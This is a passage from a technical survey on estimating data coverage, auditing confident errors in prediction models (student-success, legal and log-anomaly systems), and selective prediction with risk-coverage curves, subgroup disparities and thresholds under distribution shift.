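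The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing method, but its results use each type's share of the sample as that type's probability. A type with no cases in the sample then has a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the result is always 0%, whatever the true missing mass.

The fix follows from the leave-one-out procedure. Removing one case from a type with exactly τ cases leaves τ − 1, which is below the minimum. The Good-Turing version therefore counts all sample cases in types with τ cases or fewer, while Pal and colleagues counted only those in types with fewer than τ. For the school's records at τ = 1, the corrected figure is 4%. In the hospital data, the correction could raise the 94.9% but not lower it.

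### Measuring similarity by distance

Sorting cases by a quantity such as age requires cutoffs, and a cutoff can put a 35-year-old and a 36-year-old in different types. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues avoid this by using distance in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (2021). They rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and choose a radius ρ and a number k. A new case is covered if at least k sample points lie within distance ρ of it. As a rule of thumb, they set k to about 30, and their default radius in two dimensions is 0.1.

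The researchers demonstrated the idea on a picture of a cat. The model had to decide whether a point belonged to the cat or the background, after training on about 11,000 points sampled from the picture. They deleted all the training points in a patch around one ear and averaged results over 30 such data sets. A decision tree had an overall F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 95%, but only 62% inside the patch. It mistook 54% of the cat points there for background, compared with less than 5% overall. When the researchers put the deleted points back, the gap disappeared.

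This shows that poor coverage can cause concentrated errors, but the researchers chose a patch where it would do so. They acknowledge that the model might have predicted well enough if the patch had been entirely inside the cat's body. Without more data, an evaluator can't tell whether an uncovered region contains a feature such as an ear.

Predictions for covered cases can also be unreliable. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, generated three overlapping classes of points and mapped the covered region with k = 50 and ρ = 0.08. Much of the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another, lay inside the covered region. Points there have enough neighbours to count as covered, but the neighbours belong to different classes, so the prediction is doubtful. Coverage also has a sharp cutoff, so one point can be covered and another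 uncovered even though they are almost equally far from the data.

In the same experiment, the model's own probabilities had the opposite weakness, because far from any training data the model gave almost no chance to any class but the one it predicted. Confidence can therefore flag doubtful cases near the boundary, and coverage can flag cases that the model has no good reason to be sure about. Shahbazi and Asudeh combine the two concerns in a single score, p + q − pq, where p is the probability that a case is an outlier and q is the probability that its neighbourhood is mixed. The formula assumes that the two are independent. Across several data sets, models did worse on cases with higher scores.

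Asudeh and colleagues measure the covered share of the space of possible values, which can differ greatly from the covered share of future cases because a region that no real case ever comes from still counts as uncovered. When k is 1, leave-one-out gives a more useful number by estimating the share of future cases that are uncovered. The estimate is the number of sample points with no other sample point within the radius, divided by n. Feldman and colleagues prove that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for any fixed definition of a neighbourhood. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies the neighbourhoods of values that appear exactly k times and finds that overlaps between them don't worsen the order of the worst-case error.

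Evaluators should also be careful about how they choose the radius. Asudeh and colleagues suggest several methods, including adjusting it until a set share of the space, say 10%, is uncovered. This is a sensible way to find the emptiest regions, but the evaluator has chosen the 10% in advance, so it doesn't measure how good the data are.

### When a test finds no errors

A test that finds no errors may seem to settle the matter, but it only limits how high the error rate could plausibly be. If the error rate is θ, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For small θ, (1 − θ)ⁿ is close to e^(−nθ), so

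highest plausible error rate ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model makes no errors in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error.

The bound applies to the average over the kinds of case tested. If only 30 of the 1,000 cases came from a particular subgroup, the bound for that subgroup is about 10%, and a subgroup with no tested cases has no bound.

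The same calculation limits how common an absent type can be, if the type was chosen in advance. A limit that holds for all absent types at once has to be higher. Painsky gives the example of 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30 in New Zealand in 2006. Only 37 of the study's 75 cancer types appeared. For one absent type chosen in advance, the limit is 3/58, or about 5% of cases. The standard correction for checking all 75 types raises it to about 13%. Painsky's own formula, which doesn't depend on the number of types, gives about 9%. Each of these limits applies to a single absent type, so the missing mass, which is the combined share of all absent types, can be larger.

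### What the estimates assume

Good-Turing and the rule of three both require independent cases. If the school had entered every pupil twice, no type would appear exactly once and the estimated missing mass would be zero, even though the duplicates added no new types. *Just Wing It* (2024) analyses sequences in which each case tends to repeat the one before. For some of these, the Good-Turing estimate stays too low no matter how large the sample is.

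The PAMAP2 windows have this problem because each lasts five seconds and a new one starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data. The sample includes only two people, so it also provides little information about how a third person moves. A better check would remove all of one person's windows at once and count how many have no match among everyone else's.

Both methods also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If every type of pupil in the first school's records had at least two pupils, the estimate would be 0%, even if a fifth of the neighbouring school's pupils were unlike anyone in those records. Nobody could detect this from the first school's data alone.

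Even with independent cases and no distribution shift, someone has to decide what counts as a type. Splitting types more finely can never lower the estimate, because a pupil who is the only one of their type will still be the only one after that type is split. The table shows how the choice might affect the school's results.

| How the school sorts pupils | Types with one pupil | Estimated missing mass | Error on unseen types | Error on seen types | Overall error |
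|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year group | 0 | 0% | none seen | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Year group and background | 40 | 4% | 50% | 5% | 6.8% |
| The same, plus subjects taken | 400 | 40% | 11% | 4% | 6.8% |
| Every detail in the record | 1,000 | 100% | 6.8% | none seen | 6.8% |

The model and its errors are the same in every row. Sorting by year group hides the pupils the model often gets wrong, and sorting by every detail puts each pupil in a separate type. The second row is the most informative because it separates a small group with a high error rate from everyone else, but the school can learn this only by measuring errors. The school should also choose how to sort pupils before it sees the missing mass, because otherwise it could choose a sorting that gives almost any figure it wants.

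*The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) points out that the missing mass is always 100% for continuous data, since no value repeats exactly. It therefore counts a future case as missing only if it lies further than a chosen radius from every sample point. If N balls of that radius can cover all possible cases, the expected missing mass for a sample of n cases is at most N/(2.718n).

With 100 balls and 1,000 cases, the limit is 3.7%. But N, the number of balls, usually grows rapidly with the number of attributes. If each extra attribute multiplies N by ten, one more raises the limit to 37%, and two more raise it above 100%, where it no longer provides any guarantee.

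## Analysis of recorded predictions: models of student success

The school in the earlier examples would have to measure its model's errors to find out which pupils the model was wrong about. Galici and colleagues did this with past records from six courses at a European university. They trained models to predict which students would fail, sorted the predictions by confidence and correctness, and looked for behaviour that the misclassified students had in common. Galici's doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Algorithmic Performance in Machine Learning for Education* (2024), covers this study and a follow-up.

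### Six courses and two kinds of model

Three of the courses were flipped classes, in which students prepare online, mainly with videos, before meeting in person. The other three were massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join. The MOOC numbers leave out students who dropped out early.

| Course | Type | Students | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Algebra | Flipped | 292 | 40.0% |
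| Functional Programming | Flipped | 216 | 38.5% |
| Parallelism and Concurrency | Flipped | 147 | 37.2% |
| Digital Signal Processing | MOOC | 15,394 | 75.7% |
| Household Water Treatment and Storage | MOOC | 2,423 | 47.4% |
| Functional Programming Principles in Scala | MOOC | 18,702 | 42.2% |

The models' inputs came from the course platforms' logs. For each student and week, the researchers computed 45 indicators: 22 for control (such as how often a student paused or rewound a video), 13 for effort (such as clicks and study sessions), 7 for proactivity (such as watching videos ahead of schedule) and 3 for regularity (such as studying on the same days each week). The logs did not record what students did in class or offline. The models also used logs up to the end of the course, so their predictions would leave little time to help anyone before the final exam. The researchers suspected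 that earlier predictions would produce even more confident errors.

The two models were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the weeks of a course as a sequence. The researchers tested both with nested cross-validation. They split each course's students into ten parts with similar shares of passes and fails, trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been tested once. Within each set of nine training parts, they used a further ten-way split to choose the model's settings. They kept the settings with the highest accuracy, without considering the model's confidence.

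The researchers counted predictions with a probability of at least 75% as confident. They say they chose this threshold for convenience and left other thresholds for future work.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

The two models had comparable accuracy, but the neural network made more confident errors and the random forest left more cases uncertain. Both models made more confident errors on the flipped courses than on the MOOCs, and these errors were split about equally between failing students predicted to pass and passing students predicted to fail. The difference between the models was similar in all three flipped courses, so the researchers concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the course.

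The first of these results is partly a matter of arithmetic. The paper defines an unsure case as any low-confidence prediction, but the caption of its results figure describes only students whose outcome the model got wrong. Every error is either confident or unsure, so if two models make the same number of errors, the one with fewer confident errors must have more unsure ones. Because the figure covers only errors, it doesn't show how many of the random forest's correct predictions were unsure and would also have to be checked by a teacher.

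A low error rate can still represent many students in a large course. The paper reports that a 2% rate of confident errors in Digital Signal Processing means over 300 students, and a 4% rate in the water treatment course means more than 100. However, 4% of 2,423 is 97, so one of the water treatment figures must be rounded. The flipped courses are small, so their error rates are less certain. If the model made confident errors for 10% of the 147 students in Parallelism and Concurrency, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

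None of these rates by itself shows that a model was overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated model could get up to a quarter of its confident predictions wrong at this threshold.

The evidence of overconfidence is better for the neural network on the flipped courses. Its probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, but its accuracy was modest. In the follow-up, which used the same type of network on the Linear Algebra course, balanced accuracy averaged 73%. A calibrated model with roughly that accuracy couldn't have made most of its predictions with near-100% confidence. The researchers suspect that the training method caused the extreme probabilities. It penalizes the network more when it assigns less probability to the true outcome, so the network can reduce the penalty by making its correct training predictions more extreme.

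It is less clear whether the random forest was safer. Galici and colleagues used one threshold for both models to make the comparison fair, but a random forest's probabilities are often less extreme because its trees disagree, so the same threshold sends many more of its cases to a teacher. A fairer comparison would send the least confident 30% of each model's predictions for review and count the errors among the rest. If the neural network ranked its predictions by reliability as well as the random forest did, raising its threshold would remove its disadvantage.

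### What the misjudged students had in common

To describe the confident errors, the researchers gave each student a number y: 0 for a confident correct prediction, 1 for an unsure one and 2 for a confident error. They then fitted a linear regression,

y = β₀ + β₁v₁ + … + β₄₇v₄₇ + error

where the v's are the 45 indicators, averaged over the weeks of the course, plus gender and geographic origin. A large positive coefficient β means that students with a high value of that indicator tended to have a higher y.

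In the flipped courses, ten indicators had large coefficients. Most concerned control, such as how often students played videos or changed the playback speed. The researchers think this is because a student may replay a video when thinking hard about it or when lost, and the logs look the same in both cases. In the MOOCs, only three indicators had large coefficients, and all concerned proactivity. Some students who opened later material early were keen, while others may just have been browsing. Neither gender nor geographic origin was important.

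The regression explained more of the variation for the random forest than for the neural network, and more for MOOCs than for flipped courses. It explained little for either model in one course on functional programming. The researchers took this to confirm that training a second model to detect confident errors would not work.

The numbering places an unsure prediction halfway between a confident correct prediction and a confident error. For example, 50 confident correct predictions and 50 confident errors have an average y of 1, the same as 100 unsure predictions, so the regression can't distinguish the two groups. An indicator may have a large coefficient only because it is associated with unsure predictions. This might also be why the regression fitted the random forest better, since that model made more unsure predictions.

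The number 2 also covers two opposite mistakes. A student who worked through every video and failed gets the same code as one who hardly watched any and passed. If heavy video use goes with one mistake and light use with the other, the two effects can cancel out and leave an important indicator with a coefficient near zero. A better analysis would compare confident errors with confident correct predictions, separately for students predicted to pass and students predicted to fail.

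With 47 variables and as few as 147 students, the individual coefficients are also likely to be unstable. In Linear Algebra, the two models' results agreed on four of the ten indicators and strongly disagreed on the other six. The paper presents this part as exploratory, which seems right. The indicators it lists are hypotheses to test on other courses.

The conclusion about a second model is too strong, because when errors are rare, a useful warning can explain very little of the variation in where they occur. Suppose a model makes confident errors for 40 of 1,000 students, and a warning flags 100 students, including 20 of those 40. Checking the 100 flagged students would catch half the confident errors, even though the flag explains only about 7% of the variation.

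A linear regression can also miss patterns that a more flexible model would find. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied three models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They tried to explain each model's uncertainty from the difficulty of the question, the pupil's ability and the topics the pupil had already met. Linear regression explained at most 3.8% of the variation in uncertainty, while a random forest given the same information explained 10% to 23%, depending on the model. Most of the variation was still unexplained, so Galici and colleagues may still be right that confident errors are hard to predict.

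Some causes probably lie outside the logs. Hlosta et al. interviewed 27 students after a model had confidently made the wrong prediction about whether they would submit an assignment. The students described illness, computer trouble and changes in their family or work responsibilities. No regression on clicks could have found these causes, but the interviews suggested other data that could help, such as applications for study loans.

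The follow-up, *How Close are Predictive Models to Teachers in Detecting Learners at Risk?* (Galici, Fenu and Marras, 2023), tested whether people could spot the errors. Sixty university teachers saw graphs of four indicators for Linear Algebra students. When the model had confidently predicted failure for a student who passed, most teachers correctly predicted a pass. But when it had confidently predicted a pass for a student who failed, only 40% of teachers got the outcome right, and every teacher was wrong about one such student. The indicators seem to have misled teachers about these students in the same way they misled the model. The test is weak evidence of whether teachers or the model predict better overall, because the researchers chose the students so that the model was wrong about two thirds of them.

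### What a report on a model could contain

Galici and colleagues recommend that anyone who delivers a student success model also provide evidence about its confident errors. They suggest giving the percentage of unseen students in each group and describing the cases where the model was unsure and wrong. In the following invented example of such a report, a university tests a model on 1,000 unseen students with a threshold of 75%.

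| Group | Students | Share of all | Failed but predicted to pass | Passed but predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 640 | 64% | – | – |
| Confident and wrong | 60 | 6% | 35 | 25 |
| Unsure and correct | 180 | 18% | – | – |
| Unsure and wrong | 120 | 12% | 50 | 70 |

The model's accuracy is 82%. The table also shows that staff would need to review 300 students, and that 35 failing students would get no help if staff relied on the confident predictions. The last two columns go beyond the recommendation, but a university needs them because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, a 2026 study of beginners' computing courses, accepted an accuracy of 72% to find 87% of the students who failed, on the grounds that missing a struggling student is much worse than offering unnecessary help.

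The report should compare the uncertain predictions that were wrong with those that were right. Suppose the model made uncertain predictions for 300 students, 96 of whom joined the course late. It was wrong about 48 of the late joiners, or 50%, and 72 of the other 204 students, or 35%. Reviewers would then know to distrust uncertain predictions for late joiners, and the university might start collecting data on what those students missed. If the report said only that 48 of the 120 errors involved late joiners, readers couldn't tell whether the model was wrong more often for them than for other students.

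Confident errors need the same kind of description, arguably more urgently, because nobody will review those students. The report should also give the average confidence of the 700 confident predictions, so that readers can compare the 60 errors with the number a calibrated model would make.

### Later audits in education

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this analysis on new courses, but several have examined parts of the same problem. The closest is *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* by Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), who modelled 389 students in three theoretical computer science courses at two German universities and checked calibration as well as accuracy.

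Their random forest and XGBoost (a model that adds up many small decision trees) often gave overconfident estimates of risk, while a simpler regression model gave more moderate ones. This is evidence against treating random forests as cautious by nature. The random forest was the most accurate model within the course it was trained on, but the regression model held up better on other courses.

Schwerter and colleagues also tested their models on students from another course and another university, which Galici and colleagues could not do because they always trained and tested on students from the same course. When Schwerter and colleagues moved a model to another course at the same university, recalibration kept its probabilities close to the actual rates. At the other university, where 14% of students were at risk instead of 56%, all the models overestimated the risk even after recalibration.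 A table of confident errors from one university could therefore be badly wrong for another. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) applies a similarly strict test to seven public education datasets by holding out whole groups of students as well as random samples.

In the mathematics study, Mitton and colleagues set aside the 20% of predictions with the most uncertainty. The error rate among these was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate among the rest, so the uncertain fifth contained only about 27% to 29% of all errors, and more than 70% were among the predictions they kept.

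### Later audits in other fields

In software engineering, *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) compared performance with calibration across many classifiers and datasets. The two were only moderately correlated, and many high-performing runs had large calibration errors. Some simple classifiers had a low average calibration error but occasionally gave an extremely high probability to the wrong answer, a mistake that a count of confident errors would reveal.

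*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) does include such a count. The researchers gave three AI systems 60 questions on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Their "High-Confidence Error Rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 9.

| System | Accuracy | Confident errors, share of all questions | Confident errors, share of all errors |
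|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 88.3% | 6.7% | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 76.7% | 15.0% | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 31.7% | 19 of 19 |

The last column, derived from the published counts, shows that Meta AI gave a confidence of 9 or 10 to all its wrong answers. A lawyer who checked only its less confident answers would have caught none of the errors. But the test had only 60 questions, and the prompt told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their stated confidence.

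John and colleagues also broke accuracy down by topic and reported a steep drop on questions about a 2018 change in the law. The evidence for this is weak, because each topic had ten questions and each system got only one fewer right on the new law than on damages and contract terms.

Comparing classifiers by their number of errors can give the opposite ranking to comparing them by error rate. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested two classifiers, Jev and Laya, on short texts such as requests to a voice assistant. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, Jev made 43 confident errors on the MASSIVE dataset and Laya made 27. But Jev had made 735 confident predictions and Laya 89, so 6% of Jev's were wrong, compared with 30% of Laya's. The paper also lists which labels each classifier confused, a simple way to describe errors without regression. For example, Laya labelled 49 questions asking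 for a definition as asking for a description.

The rate of confident errors also depends on who decides which answers are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that leading question-answering systems often reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often than that. After a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence fell to about 50%. Confident errors remained common under every scoring, but the paper warns against quoting either the original or the rescored figure without saying how the answers were scored.

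The fullest report of this kind, *Lev-3B* (2026), presents a small model that flags anomalies in computer logs. It tests the model at a 90% confidence threshold on 115,013 sessions from a logging system absent from the training data. The table compares the model with two commercial systems that received no examples.

| System | Confident predictions | Share of these wrong | Confident false alarms | Confident misses |
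|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-3B | 113,021 | 1.9% | 84 | 2,105 |
| Lev-3B, recalibrated | 110,757 | 1.7% | 1 | 1,912 |
| Jev | 7,657 | 86.1% | 6,509 | 84 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 44,905 | 8.2% | 3,068 | 604 |

Lev-3B has by far the lowest share of confident predictions that were wrong, and recalibration removes nearly all its false alarms. The 1.9% figure greatly understates the problem of its misses, because anomalies are rare. One of the paper's baselines gives every session a 17.9% chance of being an anomaly, which is 14.9 percentage points too high, so the true rate must be about 3%, or roughly 3,400 sessions. Lev-3B therefore called about 60% of all anomalies normal with at least 90% confidence, and most of those errors remained after recalibration.

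## Experiments in which a model may decline to answer

The counts of confident errors in the last section all depend on a single threshold. Users can move it, and many experiments measure how a model's errors change when they do.

In selective prediction, a model answers a case only if its confidence is at or above a threshold. Otherwise it declines, usually so that a person can decide instead. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, define two measures, which most papers call coverage and selective risk:

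answered share = answered cases / all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers / answered cases

In the two-model example, Model A answers 70% of cases (700 of 1,000) and gets 2% of those wrong. Model B answers 95% and gets 8.4% of those wrong.

Model A isn't necessarily the better choice, because it declines six times as many cases. If the school raised Model B's threshold until it also answered 700 cases, Model B would decline another 250. Its error rate on answered cases would fall to 0% if those 250 included all 80 of its confident errors, or rise to 11.4% if they included none. The school would need results at more than one threshold to find the actual rate.

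### The curve and the area under it

To draw a risk-coverage curve, an evaluator starts with a confidence threshold so high that the model answers only its most confident case, then lowers it to add one case at a time. The curve plots the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. When the model answers every case, this is the ordinary error rate, which is 10% for both models.

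An ideal ordering would put every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, so a model with 90% accuracy could answer 90% of cases without an error. If it answered 95% of 1,000 cases, 50 of its 950 answers would be wrong, an error rate of 5.3%. Model B's error rate at that answered share is 8.4%, about three points worse than the ideal.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. If R₁ is the error rate for the single most confident prediction, R₂ for the two most confident, and so on up to all N, then

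area = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

An error in first place counts in all of these terms, while an error in last place counts only in R_N. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds about 0.0075 to the area, which is about 7,500 times the 0.000001 that an error in last place adds.

This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model. Suppose Models C and D each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Model C's most confident prediction is wrong, and its other 99 errors are its 99 least confident predictions. Model D gets its 800 most confident predictions right and every second one of the rest wrong. Model D looks better because its area is smaller, at 0.0107 compared with 0.0126 for Model C. But if the school plans to have the model answer 90% of cases, Model C makes one error and Model D makes 50.

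The area under the curve of error rate against answered share reflects both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores separate correct answers from errors. A model with fewer errors therefore tends to have a smaller area even if its confidence scores separate them badly. Subtracting the area under the ideal curve for a model of the same accuracy is one way to correct for this. Neither version accounts for the fact that some errors are more serious than others, and both average over answered shares that nobody may intend to use. The error rate at an answered share that is practical for a school or clinic is usually more informative.

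### Why real models fall short of the ideal curve

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between real and ideal curves to five causes. Some outcomes can't be predicted from the available information. The model may be too simple to learn the patterns that do exist, or its confidence scores may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test set makes both the threshold and the error rate uncertain. The fifth cause is a group of practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

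The paper presents these as an "error budget", a sum of terms that is at least as large as the gap. But the sum can't show how much each cause contributes. As the paper describes them in words, the first two terms are the errors the best possible model would make on the answered cases and the extra errors this model makes. These two terms alone include every error among the answered cases, so the sum exceeds the gap whatever the other terms are.

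The experiments vary one cause at a time, which makes them more informative. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot tried to improve the confidence estimates of three neural networks. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, made all three better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

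Rescaling does so little because it leaves the cases in nearly the same order. Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. A model that assigns every case the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling cases apart. If a model instead assigns 60% to every correct prediction and 55% to every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two would remove all its errors. Calibration still matters to anyone who sets the threshold at, say, 95% and expects predictions with that confidence to be right about 95% of the time.

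Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two neural networks to tell normal from abnormal cells in 917 images. They compared the better network with an average of the two and found that calibration and ordering changed in opposite directions.

| | Better single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
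| Expected calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Area under the curve | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Answered share before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal images missed | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 21 | 11 |

Chance could explain the difference in accuracy. The area under the curve was smaller for the average in all five rounds of testing, which is fairly good evidence that it ordered its errors better. The contrast between 18.3% and 72.8% is less reliable, because each figure depends on where a single error happened to fall.

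A clinic also couldn't have dealt with 72.8% of these images without a doctor. The model made confident predictions for about 668 images, but only 242 in the whole collection were normal. At least 426 of those predictions were therefore for abnormal cells, which a doctor would need to examine anyway. Most slides in a real screening programme are normal, so the reduction in doctors' work could be quite different there.

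The average made no errors in its most confident 72.8% of predictions, so all 14 of its misses were in the other 27.2%. A clinic that referred those cases to a doctor would not have acted on any of the misses. If the clinic instead acted on every prediction, the average's four extra misses would make it more harmful than the single network whenever one miss counted for more than 2.5 false alarms.

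### When declining widens the gaps between subgroups

The curve is an average over all cases, so it can improve while some subgroup does worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading cue. For example, patients with fluid around the lung are often treated with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who have not been treated yet.

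The researchers made a subgroup for each combination of the correct label and the cue. They trained a standard neural network on each dataset without subgroup labels, then raised the confidence threshold for answering. Average accuracy among answered cases rose on all five datasets. The last column below describes the subgroup that had the lowest accuracy when the model answered every case.

| Dataset | Examples | Model predicts | Misleading cue | Worst subgroup's accuracy as the model declines more |
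|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CivilComments | 448,000 texts | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
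| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Even on MultiNLI, where accuracy rose in every subgroup, the gap between subgroups widened. When the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst subgroup and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions at each threshold but chose which ones to keep without regard to subgroup. The real models did substantially worse on the worst subgroup, so declining helped the other subgroups more than it would have in the hypothetical model.

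Their explanation uses a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is correct and minus its confidence if the prediction is wrong. Confidence here is half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives its prediction. It is zero for a coin toss and 1 when p is about 88%. With a threshold of τ, the model declines every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ, so

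accuracy among answered cases = (share with margin ≥ τ) / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

Suppose the margins in each of three subgroups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curves differ only in where they are centred. A threshold of τ = 1 then has these effects:

| Centre of the margins | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Answered share at τ = 1 | Accuracy among answered cases |
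|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the first subgroup, few errors are confident enough to meet the threshold. In the third, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so declining removes a larger proportion of the correct answers than of the errors. The second subgroup improves, but the first subgroup's lead over it grows from 24 to 27 percentage points.

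Jones and colleagues prove that when a subgroup's margins follow a bell curve or one of a broad family of other symmetric shapes, a higher threshold always raises the subgroup's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below. This fits CelebA, where the worst subgroup started below 50%. The proof doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst subgroups started above 50% but had lopsided margins with a long tail of confident errors.

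The exception was a set of models trained to minimize the error of whichever subgroup was doing worst, which gave them similar accuracy in every subgroup. Declining to answer then improved accuracy in every subgroup on all five datasets, though small gaps between subgroups remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this improvement, since two subgroups can have the same accuracy but different numbers of confident errors. In these experiments, the training happened to make the subgroups' margins similar too.

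This training requires a record of each example's subgroup, which a developer often can't provide. Jones and colleagues also chose datasets already known to mislead models, so the results don't show how often declining harms a subgroup in ordinary data, but they do show that the average curve can't rule out such harm. An evaluator who knows the subgroups should calculate the answered share and the error for each subgroup at the chosen threshold.

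### Thresholds under new conditions

To guarantee an error limit rather than just estimate the error, an evaluator needs labelled cases that were kept out of training. Gogulapati (2026) shows in *ShiftGuard* how quickly the number of cases needed grows. He tested an image classifier with 92.9% accuracy and looked for thresholds that would keep the error among answered cases below 5%.

Because he considered 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and sample size, he allowed each one only a 0.05/315 chance of a false guarantee. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, he then needed at least 171 answered cases to guarantee the limit, even with no errors. With 250 labelled images, he could not guarantee it at any threshold for two of his five scores. With 1,000 labelled images, the model answered 84.8% of the test images using the best score and got 2.05% of those wrong.

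Gogulapati also found that adding a measure of distance from known images made the ordering worse. His test images came from the same collection as the training images, so few of them would have been unfamiliar. He acknowledges that the experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the distance measure helps under distribution shift.

A guarantee of this kind assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Several experiments from 2026 tested what happens when they don't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied models that interpret satellite images and had each one decline the 10% of predictions it was least confident in. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the researchers corrupted the images more severely. For the most overconfident models, declining eventually lowered accuracy, because the declined predictions were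 more accurate than the ones the models kept.

*VX-One* (2026) examined software that detects intrusions into computer networks. The researchers left one family of attacks out of training at a time and then tested the model on it. For five of the seven families in one dataset, the model's confidence in its answers was 99.9% or more on at least half of the unfamiliar attacks. Raising the confidence threshold would not help in those cases, because it would also reject most of the model's correct answers. The researchers recommend recalibrating the model on data from the conditions in which it will work.

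*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested language models by setting the threshold for answering on easy questions and applying it to hard ones, and vice versa. With a threshold set on easy questions, one model got 23.3% of its answers to hard questions wrong, far above the target. With a threshold set on hard questions, the model declined virtually all the easy ones. The 23.3% comes from a test that used a different model's score to determine which questions were hard. This test was fairer because when the researchers used the model's own score, the threshold rejected hard questions automatically and the problem disappeared.

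Methods that certify a threshold can also fail. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) set a 10% error limit for systems that make decisions with language models, and allowed a 10% chance of breaking it. Across four versions, the average error among answered cases was between 4.8% and 6.4%, within the limit. But each version broke the limit in 3 to 6 of its 27 tests under shifted conditions, while a 10% failure rate would allow about three. Compared with a simpler rule, the paper's own monitoring method had one fewer violation with one language model and three more with the other.

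A threshold set on one dataset sometimes works on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one test of long factual answers and applied them to another. Error rates were somewhat worse than on the original test but close to their targets. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, applied a fixed threshold to five new datasets. Its confidence scores often still ranked the answers usefully, but the paper concludes that a useful ranking does not establish control over the error rate.

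A confidence threshold still works in a new setting if the model's answers above it are about as likely to be right there as in the old setting. Two tests of long factual answers may be similar enough, but a new kind of cyberattack is clearly too different from earlier ones. The model's confidence can't show whether the threshold still works, so an evaluator needs some labelled cases from the new setting.

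### Why a model is unsure

When a model declines to answer, the case passes to someone else with no indication of why it was difficult. To reduce the number of cases in which the model is unsure, a developer has to know whether the input is ambiguous, the training data are sparse or the labels are noisy.

One approach is to train several models, or run one model several times with random variation, and compare the predictions. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use a standard formula based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome:

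entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them

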